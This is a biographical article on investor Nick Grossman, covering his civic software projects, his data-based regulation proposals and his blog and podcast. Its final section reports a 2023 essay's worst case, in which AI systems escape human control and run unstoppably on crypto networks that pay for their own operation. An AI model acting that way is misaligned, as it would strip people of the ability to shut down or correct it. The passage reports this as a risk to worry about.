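# Nick Grossman: from civic technology to Union Square Ventures

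## Who is Nick Grossman, and what did he build before venture capital?

Nick Grossman is a partner at Union Square Ventures (USV), a venture capital firm in New York. He joined in 2012, after working for most of a decade in urban planning and on software for cities.

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. Most of those companies fail or return little, so the firm counts on a few growing large enough to pay for the rest. The partners who run the firm look for companies, decide which to back, often sit on their boards, and take a share of the profit when the firm sells a stake at a gain. Grossman came to this work through what he calls a "twisty career".

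### From Stanford to Times Square

Grossman grew up in Brooklyn and went to Stanford University in California, expecting to study engineering or something close to it. He told Tech:NYC's *VC Spotlight* that he felt lost and isolated among the suburban strip malls and wanted to know why a place could have that effect. So he got a degree in urban studies instead.

In his third year he read Jane Jacobs's *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, a 1961 attack on planners who were clearing old neighborhoods for highways and towers. Jacobs argued that streets stay safe and lively through countless small decisions by the people who live and work on them. She thought planners should protect the conditions for that: short blocks, buildings of different ages, homes mixed with shops and workplaces, and enough people close together. Grossman took from the book a contrast between top-down and bottom-up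 ways of building things, and a belief that some kinds of innovation need an open and rather chaotic setting. He told Tech:NYC that his later interest in open-source software, and in protocols rather than platforms, is "all kind of the same idea". He made that connection looking back over some 25 years, and people tend to see their careers as more consistent in hindsight.

Grossman's first planning job was at Project for Public Spaces, where he spent three years studying how people behave in them, according to Streetsblog's author profile, *Nick Grossman*. The organization's founders set it up to put the ideas of Jane Jacobs and like-minded urbanists into practice. Between 2003 and 2005, he worked on the redesigns of Times Square and Washington Square Park, among other places. His work on Times Square came well before New York closed Broadway to cars there in 2009.

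Grossman taught himself to program on the side. In his Union Square Ventures biography, *Nick Grossman*, he credits generous strangers on the internet and "view:source", the browser command that shows a web page's code. He built websites for clients around New York, and one of those jobs brought him into OpenPlans.

### OpenPlans

Mark Gorton, the creator of the file-sharing program LimeWire, founded The Open Planning Project, later shortened to OpenPlans, in 1999. It was a nonprofit technology incubator, an organization that starts small ventures and supports them until they can stand alone. According to GeoServer's *History*, it began its first tool, a program for publishing map data, in 2001 to help residents take a more informed part in planning. Gorton sustained the group with his own money and direction. It also received grants from foundations and payments from public agencies for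 specific work.

Cities were spending billions of dollars on closed software, according to Architect's *Spontaneous Interventions #78 to #92*. OpenPlans offered them an alternative by writing open software and advising agencies on how to use it. Three terms recur in its work. Open source means that a program's developers publish its code and let anyone use, change and share it. Open data means that an agency publishes its information, such as bus timetables, in a form that outsiders can download and build on. An open standard is a published set of rules for exchanging information that anyone may adopt for free. For example, telephone standards let people call each other on different brands of phone.

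Grossman directed OpenPlans Labs, the part of the organization that developed these projects. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Center, the incubator he led created a dozen projects, including transit software and a news site about schools.

The best known of the media projects was Streetsblog, a daily news site that covers transportation from the perspective of people who walk, cycle and take the bus. Investor directories, including NFX's *Investing Profile*, list Grossman as a co-founder, but Streetsblog's own history does not support this. In his farewell post, Aaron Naparstek, the site's first editor, recalled pitching the idea to Gorton in January 2006. Streetsblog (2014) named Naparstek as the founder and OpenPlans as the parent organization. For the site's twentieth anniversary, Streetsblog's *Thursday's Headlines* (2026) also credited Naparstek with its first real story,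 published on June 16, 2006, about free parking for city employees.

In that history, Grossman is the "web designer/developer behind Streetsblog". In his farewell post, *Naparstek Steps Down as Editor-in-Chief of Streetsblog*, Naparstek (2010) thanks Grossman and his Labs team for designing, developing and maintaining the organization's sites. That is a substantial role in an online publication, and someone might loosely call him a "co-founder". But NFX also lists him as a current ball boy at the US Open tennis tournament, so its entry is weak evidence against the site's own account.

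Streetsblog had influence. In 2007 it published a confidential city plan to turn avenues in Naparstek's Brooklyn neighborhood into faster one-way roads. According to Naparstek (2019), in *Our 20,000 Post! Streetsblog's Original Boss Aaron Naparstek Marks the Occasion*, 700 people came to a committee meeting that normally drew 20. OpenPlans, now spelled Open Plans, still publishes Streetsblog in 2026.

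The incubator, OpenPlans, is usually credited with three software projects. According to O'Reilly's speaker biography *Nick Grossman*, it "pioneered" the Open311 standard, founded the largest open-source project in public transit, and built New York's real-time bus data platform. Each claim has some truth, but OpenPlans had partners on all three projects, and they did much of the work.

### Open311: reporting a pothole

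Many North American cities run a telephone line, 311, for non-emergency problems. New York's took more than 50,000 calls a day in 2017, according to Ashlock (2017) in *Intro to Open311*. By the late 2000s residents were also sending complaints through websites and phone apps, and each new channel made more work. *Open311 introduced* (2013), by the British civic technology group mySociety, gives the example of an emailed report of a broken paving slab, which a call-center worker would copy into a database or another email before anyone could act on it. mySociety knew the problem well because its own site, FixMyStreet, had been sending such emails.

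Open311 is a common format that takes out the copying. An exchange goes like this:

1. The app requests the city's list of services. Each one, such as pothole repair or graffiti removal, has a code.
2. The resident picks a service, and the app sends its code to the city's computer with a location, a description and perhaps a photo.
3. The city's system puts the report straight into the work queue of the right department and returns a tracking number.
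4. The app uses that number to look up progress, so the resident can learn when the city has closed the case.

Because every participating city follows the same rules, an app that works with San Francisco's system should also work with Washington's. The format also gives cities some protection from their suppliers. mySociety warned that some vendors deliberately built systems that could not connect to outside services, then charged extra for each connection. mySociety charged governments less if they used Open311, partly because its own costs fell.

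The project's own account, Open311's *International Coordination for Local Collaboration*, credits several people and organizations with pioneering it. John Geraci started an online discussion in about 2009 on opening up New York's 311 system. The Open Planning Project (OpenPlans) had been developing the same idea, and it set up the Open311 website and began coordinating the interested cities. In June 2009, Washington became the first city to go live with an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that outside programs use to exchange data with a system. Alissa Black and Jay Nath in San Francisco then led the drafting of a shared specification, with help from OpenPlans. Philip Ashlock was central to OpenPlans' work on the project.

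The standard is still used on a modest scale. In April 2026 the server list kept by Open311 had 25 places with official connections, including Chicago, Boston, Toronto, Helsinki and Cologne. Eleven were in the United States and eight in Germany. The list did not include New York, where the discussion began, or Los Angeles and Seattle, which American City & County's *Big cities try 'open 311'* named among the five cities in the original joint announcement. The list may well be incomplete, and it doesn't show how many residents file reports this way. Still, 25 places after some sixteen years is far from the universal format its backers had in mind.

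### MTA Bus Time: where is the bus?

On February 1, 2011, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's subways and buses, began publishing the live positions of buses on the B63 route in Brooklyn. Until then, only riders on 34th Street had live information, from a proprietary system that would have tied the MTA to an expensive contract if the agency had expanded it. Streetsblog's *Real-Time Bus Info Arrives Along the B63* (2011) reported that the new system came from an open-source collaboration with OpenPlans.

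The equipment on the bus is simple, and the harder processing happens on a central server. According to MTA's *Technology*, a satellite positioning device on each bus transmits the bus's location and the text on its destination sign. Tall buildings block or distort satellite signals, so the device fills the gaps by dead reckoning, estimating the present position from the last known one and the movement since. The server combines the reports with maps, schedules and earlier positions to infer whether the bus is in service, on which route and in which direction. It then predicts the arrival time at each stop ahead. Riders get this information on the web or by text message, and outside developers get the same data free for their own apps.

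OpenPlans built only part of this system, and it started from existing software. The server ran on OneBusAway, open-source software that students at the University of Washington had created for Seattle in 2008. Brian Ferris of OneBusAway described the B63 pilot as a partnership between his project and OpenPlans, and emphasized that the code and data were open from the first day. According to ITS International's *New York pioneers online mobile real-time bus tracking*, the consultancy Cambridge Systematics designed and built the server software with OpenPlans as its subcontractor. Other companies supplied the hardware.

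Of the three projects, this one reached the most people in Grossman's own city. The MTA equipped Staten Island and the Bronx in 2012 and began on the other boroughs in 2013, under a plan that covered about 6,000 buses and 2.5 million riders. Within a few years, according to METRO Magazine, people were using the service more than five million times a month, including 1.7 million times by text message, which doesn't require a smartphone. Buses reported their positions every 30 seconds until 2025, when the MTA began moving to intervals of 5 to 15 seconds. In March 2026, the agency presented a rebuilt rider app that updates bus locations every five seconds (MTA, 2026).

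### OpenTripPlanner: bus, bike or both?

OpenTripPlanner finds routes that mix kinds of transport, such as a bicycle ride to a station, a train, and a walk at the other end. It models a region's streets and transit lines using open data from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain, and timetables that many agencies publish in a standard format called the General Transit Feed Specification. It then searches the combined network for good itineraries. The current version searches the transit part in rounds. The first round finds every stop a traveler can reach with a single vehicle, the second adds the stops that need one change, and so on. The program keeps the earliest arrival for each stop.

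TriMet, the transit agency of Portland, Oregon, started the project with grant money and a three-day workshop in July 2009. The developers of three earlier open-source transit programs attended, including Ferris. OpenPlans coordinated development until 2012. By early 2013, the software was Portland's main trip planner, and public versions were running in at least ten countries, according to OpenTripPlanner's project history. The word "founded" in the speaker biography therefore omits the role of TriMet, which had the idea and secured the money. TriMet's *About OpenTripPlanner* names TriMet and OpenPlans as the first coordinators.

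The project has continued long after OpenPlans's involvement ended. The transportation team left in 2013 to form an independent consultancy, Conveyal, and Norwegian transit organizations later led development of a second version, released in 2020. Norway and Finland run national journey planners on the software. Boston, Los Angeles, Atlanta and New York State also use it, and Portland's installation produces about 40,000 trip plans on a typical weekday. The developers released version 2.9.0 on March 18, 2026. Whether or not it is the largest open-source project in transit, it has spread much further than Open311. One likely reason is that OpenTripPlanner is useful to a single agency on its own, whereas a reporting standard gains most of its value once many cities and app makers adopt it.

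Grossman's role in the three projects was managerial. According to *Nick Grossman*, a profile in the business directory The Org, he oversaw their development as director of OpenPlans Labs. Other people, such as Ashlock and Ferris, appear in the technical histories instead.

### Civic Commons, MIT and Harvard

Cities with the same needs kept buying or building the same software separately, a problem Grossman's earlier civic ventures had exposed. His last one, Civic Commons, helped governments share code and good practice. The team began inside OpenPlans, and Grossman became its managing director at Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into local government. OpenPlans later gave up software development and went back to campaigning for safer and more livable streets.

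By then Grossman had moved to USV, at first to work on public policy. He stayed involved in research as a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab's Center for Civic Media and an affiliate of the Berkman Center for Internet and Society at Harvard Law School. He also advised the Data & Society Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and a Harvard Kennedy School program on the use of data in city government.

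## How did he join Union Square Ventures, and how did he want platforms regulated?

Brad Burnham, one of USV's founders, recruited Grossman over lunch. The two had met six or seven years earlier through urban planning, and Burnham had mentored him since. Burnham expected the internet to cause hard policy disputes over copyright, privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). He thought someone with experience in both technology and public-interest work could help the firm think them through. Grossman told Tech:NYC that the job was "very undefined". It might have led to a new organization or to work with the companies USV invests in.

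Sources disagree about when he started. Project DISCO's *Union Square Ventures' Nick Grossman on Building the Future for Startups*, an interview on a technology policy site, puts it at the end of 2011. Tech:NYC gives 2012, and the business directory The Official Board gives 2014. The 2014 date is wrong, because Grossman posted *Hacking Society* (2012) on USV's website that April, and The Next Web's *Union Square Ventures adds technology 'advocate' to its payroll* (2012) reported the appointment on May 7. The two earlier dates could both be right if he helped with a campaign in late 2011 and took a formal post some months later.

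His title at USV changed as his job did. At first he was an "advocate", and USV paid for only part of his work. His Berkman Center profile lists him as "Advocate-in-Residence", while he called himself the firm's "activist in residence" in his slides for a Princeton talk, *Peer Progress and Regulation 2.0* (2013). By about 2014 he was general manager of policy and outreach. A later speaker biography still lists him as a general manager, but describes him as investing as well as leading the policy work. He then became a partner, which is his title on the Union Square Ventures website.

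### The fight over SOPA and PIPA

The campaign Grossman joined opposed two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and advertisers to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Critics feared that whole sites could be shut down because of what a few users had uploaded. That would have hurt USV, which had stakes in Twitter and Tumblr.

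In June 2011, before Grossman arrived, USV and 53 other venture capitalists sent Congress a letter against PIPA, according to AVC's *Opposing The Protect IP Act* (2011). AVC is the blog of Fred Wilson, who founded USV with Burnham. Burnham explained there that the investors wanted no tax breaks or favors and were "asking for restraint."

On January 18, 2012, more than 115,000 websites joined a protest, some by blacking out their pages. Waging Nonviolence's *The day Aaron Swartz helped make the Internet go dark* (2013) reports over four million emails to Congress and eight million phone calls. Within days, the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, pulled PIPA. Wilson recalled in AVC's *Posts from January 2012* that a contact in Congress gave him the news half an hour early.

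According to Project DISCO, Grossman worked with USV and the coalitions of companies, activists and public interest groups to organize the January protests, online and off. He and the partners concluded that they should talk to lawmakers early instead of leaving that to established industries.

His daily work became helping portfolio companies' lawyers and executives with legal and regulatory problems, and speaking for startups to lawmakers, regulators, academics and advocacy groups. The subjects included ride-hailing, patents and Bitcoin. With Splice, a service on which musicians remix one another's tracks, he worked on building copyright licenses into the product. Most of these companies were tiny and had no lobbyists, and they threatened businesses that had them. Someone once told him that this was "the worst possible quadrant to be in" politically.

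Grossman supported some regulation. In 2015 USV argued for the federal net neutrality rules, which restricted internet providers in advance, and he wrote posts supporting them.

### Permission or data

USV's general answer to these disputes was Regulation 2.0. Under this framework, a business may operate without asking permission first if it reports openly on what it does, and regulators check the reported data against their rules. Grossman set out the principles at Princeton in February 2013, and Wilson summarized them soon afterwards in AVC's *Data, Transparency, and Regulation*. Wilson described the framework as joint work with many people, including the writer Steven Johnson.

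Grossman explained his views on regulation most fully in *Regulation, the Internet Way* (2015), a paper for a Harvard Kennedy School series on regulatory reform in cities. He describes a 1.0 model that controls who can enter a market. A city can't afford to watch every taxi driver every day, so it tests, licenses and inspects them before they start, and often limits their number. Once they are on the road, it checks them occasionally.

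Under the 2.0 model, people can join easily, and their activity is then monitored. Grossman took the model from platforms, meaning products run by one company through which other people trade, publish or communicate. Someone can start selling on eBay, or driving for Lyft, with little paperwork. Each transaction then leaves a record, which for a ride includes the pickup point, route and payment. Buyers and sellers, or passengers and drivers, also rate each other. The platform uses these records and ratings to decide whom to trust and whom to remove. Grossman argued that eBay could never have grown if it had required a licensing test and an inspection visit for every seller.

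He wanted governments to treat platforms as platforms treat their users, with freedom to operate in return for data. He called this re-regulating, not deregulating, and listed several things that would change with it:

- Rules would no longer need a sharp line between professionals and amateurs, such as someone who rents out a flat for one weekend.
- Regulators would try a policy on a small scale, look at the results and adjust it. Grossman's warning example was HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance site, which launched nationwide in October 2013 and crashed.
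- Society would accept more risk at the start in order to have less in total, because mistakes would come to light sooner.

The whole proposal depends on the last of these. Grossman said a relaxed start doesn't work unless regulators learn the outcomes almost immediately.

In one of Wilson's examples, regulation by data depended on records that the old model had produced, a difficulty that neither of them discussed. New York wanted to catch restaurants that poured cooking oil into the sewers. City analysts compared a map of blocked sewers with records of which restaurants had a contract for hauling away grease, and 95% of the suspects they gave to inspectors turned out to be dumping. The records existed because a city agency already required restaurants to have a hauler.

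### Why Grossman thought change was due

Grossman relied on Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, for the history behind his argument. Perez counts five since 1771: early industrialization, steam, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. Each begins with a rush of investment that creates new fortunes, disrupts old trades, and often ends in a crash. Laws and habits then adapt, and a calmer period of wide adoption follows. By then, the new technology's way of doing things has become what Perez calls "common sense".

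Grossman added that licensing itself came from such an adjustment. He cited the historian Robert Wiebe on the United States after 1877, when people moved from close-knit towns into cities full of strangers, and anyone with a bag of pills could pass for a doctor. Reformers created regulatory agencies to restore trust. Grossman reasoned that if those agencies suited the industrial city, networked information should bring a different kind of institution. He was still using Perez's scheme in February 2017, in slides for the French telecoms regulator.

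The history makes it plausible that regulation will change, but it doesn't show that it will change in the way Grossman hoped. His timing is also imprecise. He said each surge lasts about 50 years, but by the dates he listed, the completed ones lasted between 33 and 63 years. He also placed 2015 near the middle of a surge that began 44 years earlier, in 1971.

### Seattle and the 300 cars

In the spring of 2014 a committee of Seattle's city council voted on rules for companies such as Uber, Lyft and Sidecar. The draft gave two reasons for them: public safety, and the harm that unlicensed competition was doing to licensed taxi drivers. The main provisions were:

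- at most 300 ride-hailing cars in the city, counting all companies together
- at most 16 hours of driving per car per week
- a special permit for drivers, with an in-person test, a defensive driving course and a criminal background check
- vehicle inspections at state-approved facilities, and commercial insurance
- one company per driver, and a physical office in Seattle for each company

Together, the first two limits would have allowed an average of about 29 cars on the road at any moment in the whole city. Safety seems an unlikely reason for limits that low.

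Grossman wrote a rival ordinance of one paragraph. It would let any for-hire car service, including an ordinary taxi company, opt out of the existing regulations. In exchange, the service would have to take bookings and payments electronically, have drivers and passengers rate each other, and offer a public data feed that outsiders could use to audit its safety, performance and fairness of access. He admitted that this "may sound ridiculous" and meant it as an illustration.

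The council passed a compromise in July 2014. It dropped the 300-car cap, expanded the insurance requirements and allowed more traditional taxis. The companies got the open market that they most wanted without providing the data that Grossman thought they should give in return. His version also has a gap because it doesn't require insurance, and data can help establish who caused a crash but can't pay the medical bills.

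Grossman conceded in the paper that large platforms would hesitate to share data unless it spared them something worse, and that many agencies had neither the software nor the staff to use a live feed. He also conceded that founders were wary of registering with regulators at all, having watched others build an audience first and ask for forgiveness later. He thought taxi owners could fairly complain that they had invested under the old rules, and he proposed offering them the lighter regime too. He acknowledged that ratings leave out third parties, such as the neighbors of an Airbnb flat or tenants facing higher rents, and he had only rough ideas for including them. Neighbors might join the rating system, and guests might answer one question after each stay, such as whether the flat had a smoke alarm.

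### The $100 kitchen

In a later post for Union Square Ventures Grossman developed one idea from the paper, "alternative compliance". A business would choose between the existing rules and a parallel set that relied on data. His example was people who sell meals from home. California required a commercial kitchen with separate sinks of set dimensions, shielded light bulbs and more, at a cost of about $50,000. Under the alternative a cook could start for about $100:

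1. The cook registers with an online platform that meets basic standards.
2. Every sale carries a verified customer review, and the platform shows customers the cook's experience and ratings.
3. The platform gives the health department summary data and helps with specific inquiries where there is evidence of harm.
4. In return, the platform is not liable for what its cooks do.
5. Cooks can download their own data, so that no single platform can hold on to them.

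He insisted that the choice be "either / or, not both". If officials used the new data to enforce the old kitchen rules, they would just shut the cooks down more efficiently. He therefore argued that businesses needed immunity from the old rules while they proved themselves.

This makes the bargain clearer than the paper did, but it leaves the regulator without a standard to judge platforms by. In Wilson's 2013 summary, companies answered to rules that regulators set. Without the kitchen rules, an unsafe kitchen has to be defined some other way, and Grossman offered only the target of results "as good or better" than before, to be worked out sector by sector. He also said that getting the platform's immunity right would be hard. That immunity is a large concession, because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the stronger reasons for a platform to remove a dangerous cook.

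### Did platforms share honest data?

Grossman stated his view most bluntly in *Here's the solution to the Uber and Airbnb problems* (2015), published on July 23 after Uber had defeated New York mayor Bill de Blasio in a fight over its growth. He wrote that companies must give regulators their data "un-massaged, and in real time", and accept the consequences, even if the data showed that Uber was making New York's traffic worse or Airbnb was making San Francisco's housing less affordable. He defended the habit of breaking rules first, arguing that officials would nearly always refuse if companies asked for permission. But he agreed with the journalist Kim-Mai Cutler that the two sides didn't trust each other, and admitted, "I'm not sure how we get there."

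New York had already tested that trust in May 2014, when the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed Airbnb's records. The company fought the demand, then handed over anonymized data. In October Schneiderman reported that 72% of the short-term rentals, more than 25,000, appeared to break zoning or other laws, according to Business Insider's *Here's why companies like Airbnb should share their data with the government*. Wilson was urging companies to share data because it could show that people's fears were unfounded, but Airbnb's data supported the fear that many rentals were illegal.

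The case gives some support to both Grossman and his critics. As he said, a company will resist sharing records that it expects prosecutors to use, and New York had offered Airbnb nothing in exchange. But New York needed a subpoena to get the data. Airbnb also had other ways to protect itself. In November 2015 it defeated a San Francisco ballot measure that would have put stricter limits on hosts (Fortune, 2015).

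New York City's next attempt was a 2018 bill, Intro 981, that required Airbnb to report its listings. In AVC's *Airbnb and NYC*, Wilson supported the reporting but opposed using it to pursue hosts, which was close to Grossman's "either / or". The council passed the bill that summer, but a federal judge blocked it in January 2019, finding that a demand for so many private records probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The city settled in 2020 for narrower reporting. In September 2023, after nearly a decade of disputes over data, it went back to requiring permission first. It began to enforce a different law, under which hosts must register with the city before they take short-term bookings.

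Uber's conduct was a bigger problem for the proposal. Its Greyball program identified officials who were trying to catch its drivers and showed them a false version of the app. Fortune (2017) called it a "cop-dodging" program and reported that Uber had recently canceled it. Grossman's model depends on records the regulated company collects and supplies. A regulator would need an independent check on those records, such as road sensors, court-ordered audits or heavy penalties for falsification. Grossman didn't work out any of these in detail.

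### Severe harms and private records

Ratings work best when harm is frequent, small and visible to the customer, like a rude driver or a dirty room. Fortune (2014) mentioned an Uber-affiliated driver who ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. The pedestrian had no account through which to rate the driver, and removing the driver afterwards would not undo the harm. Fortune also complained more broadly that platforms make their money by passing responsibility on to others.

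Grossman accepted that the stakes are higher in transportation, finance and health, but he still wanted to look for data-based rules there. In his post on alternative compliance, he suggested collecting acceleration and other driving data from cars, which could identify a reckless driver before an accident. He also recommended starting in a narrow field with fairly low stakes, under a government with the power to act alone. That is sensible, though it excludes many of the examples he had used. Even a small trial may be hard to arrange. In the comments under AVC's *Video Of The Week*, which featured his 2016 talk "Regulating With Data", a reply that is evidently his says that city and state powers overlap, and that New York's two governments squabble over everything.

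Privacy is a harder problem, because a live record of rides shows where people sleep, worship and see a doctor. Grossman knew the danger. In "Winning on Trust", a guest post reproduced in AVC's *Posts from regulation 2.0*, he cited Twitter's court fight to protect an Occupy protester's data from prosecutors, and predicted that companies that earned users' trust would win. He also thought companies should comply with lawful requests. That post is hard to reconcile with a permanent government feed of unedited data. In his 2016 talk, he suggested two solutions. Independent data brokers could stand between companies and the state, or agencies could use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. The same commenter conceded that brokers would be "tough to get right" and that the encryption was at an early stage.

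Fortune (2016) proposed a rival plan, in which platforms carry out the public task themselves, for example by calculating and collecting hotel tax and paying it to the city. The government then needs no detailed user records, but it has to trust the platform's calculations. The method also works better for taxes than for crashes.

### Workers and the firm's own interest

The platform's data also affects drivers and cooks. In *The Taking Economy* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo and the ethnographer Alex Rosenblat argued that companies such as Uber use what they know to manipulate both customers and workers, and that consumer protection agencies should step in. Rosenblat worked at Data & Society, the institute Grossman had advised.

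Grossman wanted the law to give drivers access to their own trip records, ratings and earnings. This would strengthen them against the platforms and might, he thought, make more complex labor rules unnecessary. His colleague Albert Wenger went further and proposed live access to prices, supply and demand, so that software could find drivers the best rates. Both proposals would help drivers who can choose between several companies, but they would not provide sick pay, or a hearing for drivers whose accounts a company has closed. In his July 2015 post, Grossman noted that drivers' chief complaint was probably how fast a platform could drop them for poor performance, which he mentioned as a sign that accountability worked.

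USV stood to gain from much of this. Wilson acknowledged it in AVC's *Why We Spend So Much Time On Policy Stuff*, calling the policy work "ultimately an investment in the success of our portfolio companies". Low entry costs help young companies, which the firm invests in, and immunity from lawsuits makes platforms more valuable. Other parts of the plan would have burdened platforms, especially giving regulators live data and letting workers take their records to a competitor. USV's own holdings don't fit a simple account of self-interest either. In the comments under the same post, someone who appears to be Wilson explains that the firm invested in Hailo, a taxi app, partly because it worked with licensed cabs in New York and London.

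## What has he argued on his blog and podcast, including about AI?

Grossman was blogging before he joined USV, and his blog has moved several times since. By late 2013 it was at nickgrossman.is, where he later posted his proposal for Uber and Airbnb. By June 2023 he was writing on Mirror, which stores posts on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers that no single one can alter. Mirror merged with a similar service, Paragraph, in May 2024, and Grossman's blog is now there. His podcast, which began in June 2024, uses nickgrossman.xyz. USV had invested in both blogging companies, according to AVC (2024), so Grossman was also trying out products his firm had backed.

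He also posts on USV's website, but less often than he used to. USV lists nine of his posts from part of 2020, starting around when the pandemic began, and more than half are about the pandemic. It lists four from between December 2024 and July 2026, all about AI companies or the market for them.

### The slow hunch

The blog and podcast are both called *The Slow Hunch*, after an idea in Steven Johnson's book *Where Good Ideas Come From*. A slow hunch starts vague and takes years to become useful, as the person who has it learns more and runs into other people's ideas.

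Johnson also wrote about the commonplace book, a scrapbook in which thinkers such as Darwin copied passages from their reading next to their own notes. As Grossman explains it, the method works only if the owner keeps re-reading, because an old note may connect with something learned since. Around 2010, soon after reading Johnson's book, Grossman wrote a post asking for a digital version. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have now made one practical. Johnson has helped build one, Google's NotebookLM.

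### From platforms to protocols

Grossman told Tech:NYC that USV's biggest slow hunch, which it has pursued for at least a decade, is the move from platforms to protocols. Email, for example, runs on a protocol, so anyone can set up an email service and reach users of all the others. Facebook is a platform, and a person who leaves it loses contact with the people who stay. Grossman expects that, over time, people will develop common ways of solving a problem, and he thinks these can be more open than a company's product.

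This is why Bitcoin interested him and his colleagues in 2012. They saw it as a set of standards like those behind the web and email, as well as a kind of money. The older protocols carry messages but don't keep a shared record of who owns what or who follows whom, so companies ended up keeping those records. A blockchain can hold them in public, where any developer can build on them. Fred Wilson gave this as a reason for moving his blog, AVC, onto a blockchain service in 2024, and he credited a post by Grossman with explaining the benefit well.

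Grossman adds that USV invests in both platforms and protocols. He describes a pendulum swinging between them because each suits different moments in a technology's life. This view is more realistic than predicting that protocols will win everywhere, but it makes the hunch hard to test. If protocols lose ground for ten years, he can say that the pendulum has swung the other way. To make the hunch testable, he would need to say in advance what makes the pendulum swing.

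Two of his podcast interviews cover the difficulties facing open protocols. Bluesky began inside Twitter as a project to turn the site into an open protocol, and its chief executive, Jay Graber, negotiated its independence before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Graber wants users to be able to leave if they dislike a change. The founders of Farcaster, another open social network, told Grossman that they had spent too much effort on architecture early on and too little on finding users. Farcaster's open design allows competing apps, but they also discussed how surprisingly hard it was to build them.

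### Trust and other subjects

In *Winning on Trust*, his late 2013 post on user rights, Grossman argued that platforms look a lot like governments because they build the equivalent of roads, set the ground rules, and have to deal with privacy, free expression and enforcement. Online trade first required strangers to trust each other, which eBay's ratings made possible. Services like Airbnb then had to win the public's trust. Grossman thought the next problem was whether users could trust the platforms themselves, since they held more and more of their users' data.

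He expected competition to help, because moving from Facebook to Google is easier than moving from the United States to Canada. His evidence included a jump in traffic in June 2013 to DuckDuckGo, a private search engine that USV had backed, when news broke of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. But switching search engines is easier than switching social networks, because it takes a minute and doesn't require anyone else to move. Grossman's argument for protocols addresses this problem better than his argument from competition.

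He returned to trust in a later post on "structural alignment". USV looks for companies whose business model gives them a reason to treat users well, which is more reliable than a promise to do so. In "Doing Less", he wrote that he and his colleagues often advise founders to raise less money than they could, because each sale of stock shrinks the founders' share. It also shrinks the share of earlier investors, such as USV. Some of his posts have little to do with technology. In "Everyone is broken and life is hard", he wrote that every person he knew was dealing with something profoundly difficult, and that remembering this should make people kinder.

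### The podcast

Grossman announced his podcast, *The Slow Hunch*, in June 2024 (USV, 2024). He interviews people about how their ideas took shape, including the detours and near misses. In his notes for the show, he explains that inventions people remember as a single flash of insight often come from many smaller ideas that merged over a long time (*The Slow Hunch*, 2026).

He had released 18 episodes by February 4, 2026, each between 47 and 86 minutes long. Four came out in 2024, thirteen in 2025 and one in 2026. In June 2026 the Apple Podcasts page for Grossman's *The Slow Hunch* still had the February episode as the latest. One of the 18 is a compilation, and the other 17 are interviews:

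- **AI:** Fraser Kelton, formerly head of product at OpenAI; Steven Johnson; Jake Heller of the legal software company Casetext; Alex Komoroske of Common Tools
- **Crypto:** Muneeb Ali of Stacks; Amir Haleem of Helium; Aaron Wright of Tribute Labs; Juan Benet of Protocol Labs; MC Lader and Marvin Ammori, who helped build Uniswap
- **Social networks:** Jay Graber of Bluesky; Dan Romero and Varun Srinivasan of Farcaster
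- **Investing:** Zoe Weinberg of the fund ex/ante; Fred Wilson and Brad Burnham of USV
- **Other businesses:** Dani Grant of Jam, which makes tools for fixing software bugs; Ben Leventhal of the restaurant company Blackbird; Matthew Prince of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare; the musician Clyde Lawrence

Heller's company, Casetext, worked on legal research software for a decade with mixed results. OpenAI then gave it early access to GPT-4, before ChatGPT came out, and Heller turned the whole company toward AI in two weeks. Thomson Reuters bought it for $650 million in 2023. Ten years in legal software may have prepared Heller to see what the model could do, but GPT-4 may also have rescued a company whose original idea had stalled.

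The podcast doesn't show which of these is more common, because the guests are mostly people whose ideas worked out. At least seven of the 17 interviews are with founders or chief executives of companies USV had backed. The interviews explain well how successful ideas developed, but they don't show that slow ideas do better than quick ones.

### The best and worst cases for AI

Grossman's fullest public statement on AI risk is *AI + Crypto*, a short essay he published in June 2023. "Crypto" here means shared computer networks, usually built on a blockchain, that pay their participants in digital tokens. He used Perez's history of technological revolutions to describe both technologies as part of the unfinished shift from an industrial society to a digital one. He wrote that AI supplies digital knowledge and crypto supplies digital proof.

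In the best case, people can finally use AI to make sense of the data that companies and governments have been collecting for decades. They can use software by typing or speaking in ordinary language, so they use it for far more things. Progress speeds up in health, education, climate and many other areas.

AI also creates two problems in this version. People have trouble telling what is real and who said or did what, and the largest technology companies pull further ahead because they have the most data, computing power, capital and customers.

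Grossman hoped crypto would help with both. Digital signatures and permanent records would show where a piece of media, a payment or a program came from. Crypto networks would also spread computing across many companies, people and places, and provide open alternatives to the big companies' app stores and online identity systems. He wrote that USV was investing to help bring this about.

Mirror attached this kind of proof to the essay itself. Grossman's signature depends on a private key, a long secret number that only he should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. The check can't show that the text is true, or even that a human wrote it, and someone could also sign a fake video. Signatures can help a newspaper prove that a photograph is its own, but the reader still has to decide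 whether to trust the newspaper. They also work without a blockchain, and web browsers have used them for decades to verify sites. A blockchain adds a public, dated record that no single company can quietly edit.

His answer to market power is also incomplete. He listed four advantages that large companies have: computing power, data, capital and access to customers. Crypto networks might spread the computing power, and open app stores might help small companies reach customers, but neither gives a small company the data or capital of a large one.

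In the worst case, AI systems escape human control and pursue their own goals, and people worry about extinction rather than their jobs. A company can switch off a system that runs in its own data center, but Grossman feared that AI could spread to crypto networks that nobody can shut down and pay for its own operation there. The early benefits of both technologies would then look like bait. He concluded that crypto gives people something to trust if they keep control of AI, but will probably make things worse if they lose it, and could even make the escape possible.

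This was candid for a crypto investor to publish. In the same month, USV published a post on existential risk from AI and another, "Software That You Can't Shut Down", on how being impossible to shut down is a core feature of crypto systems. The feature that protects a dissident's website from a censor would also protect a dangerous program.

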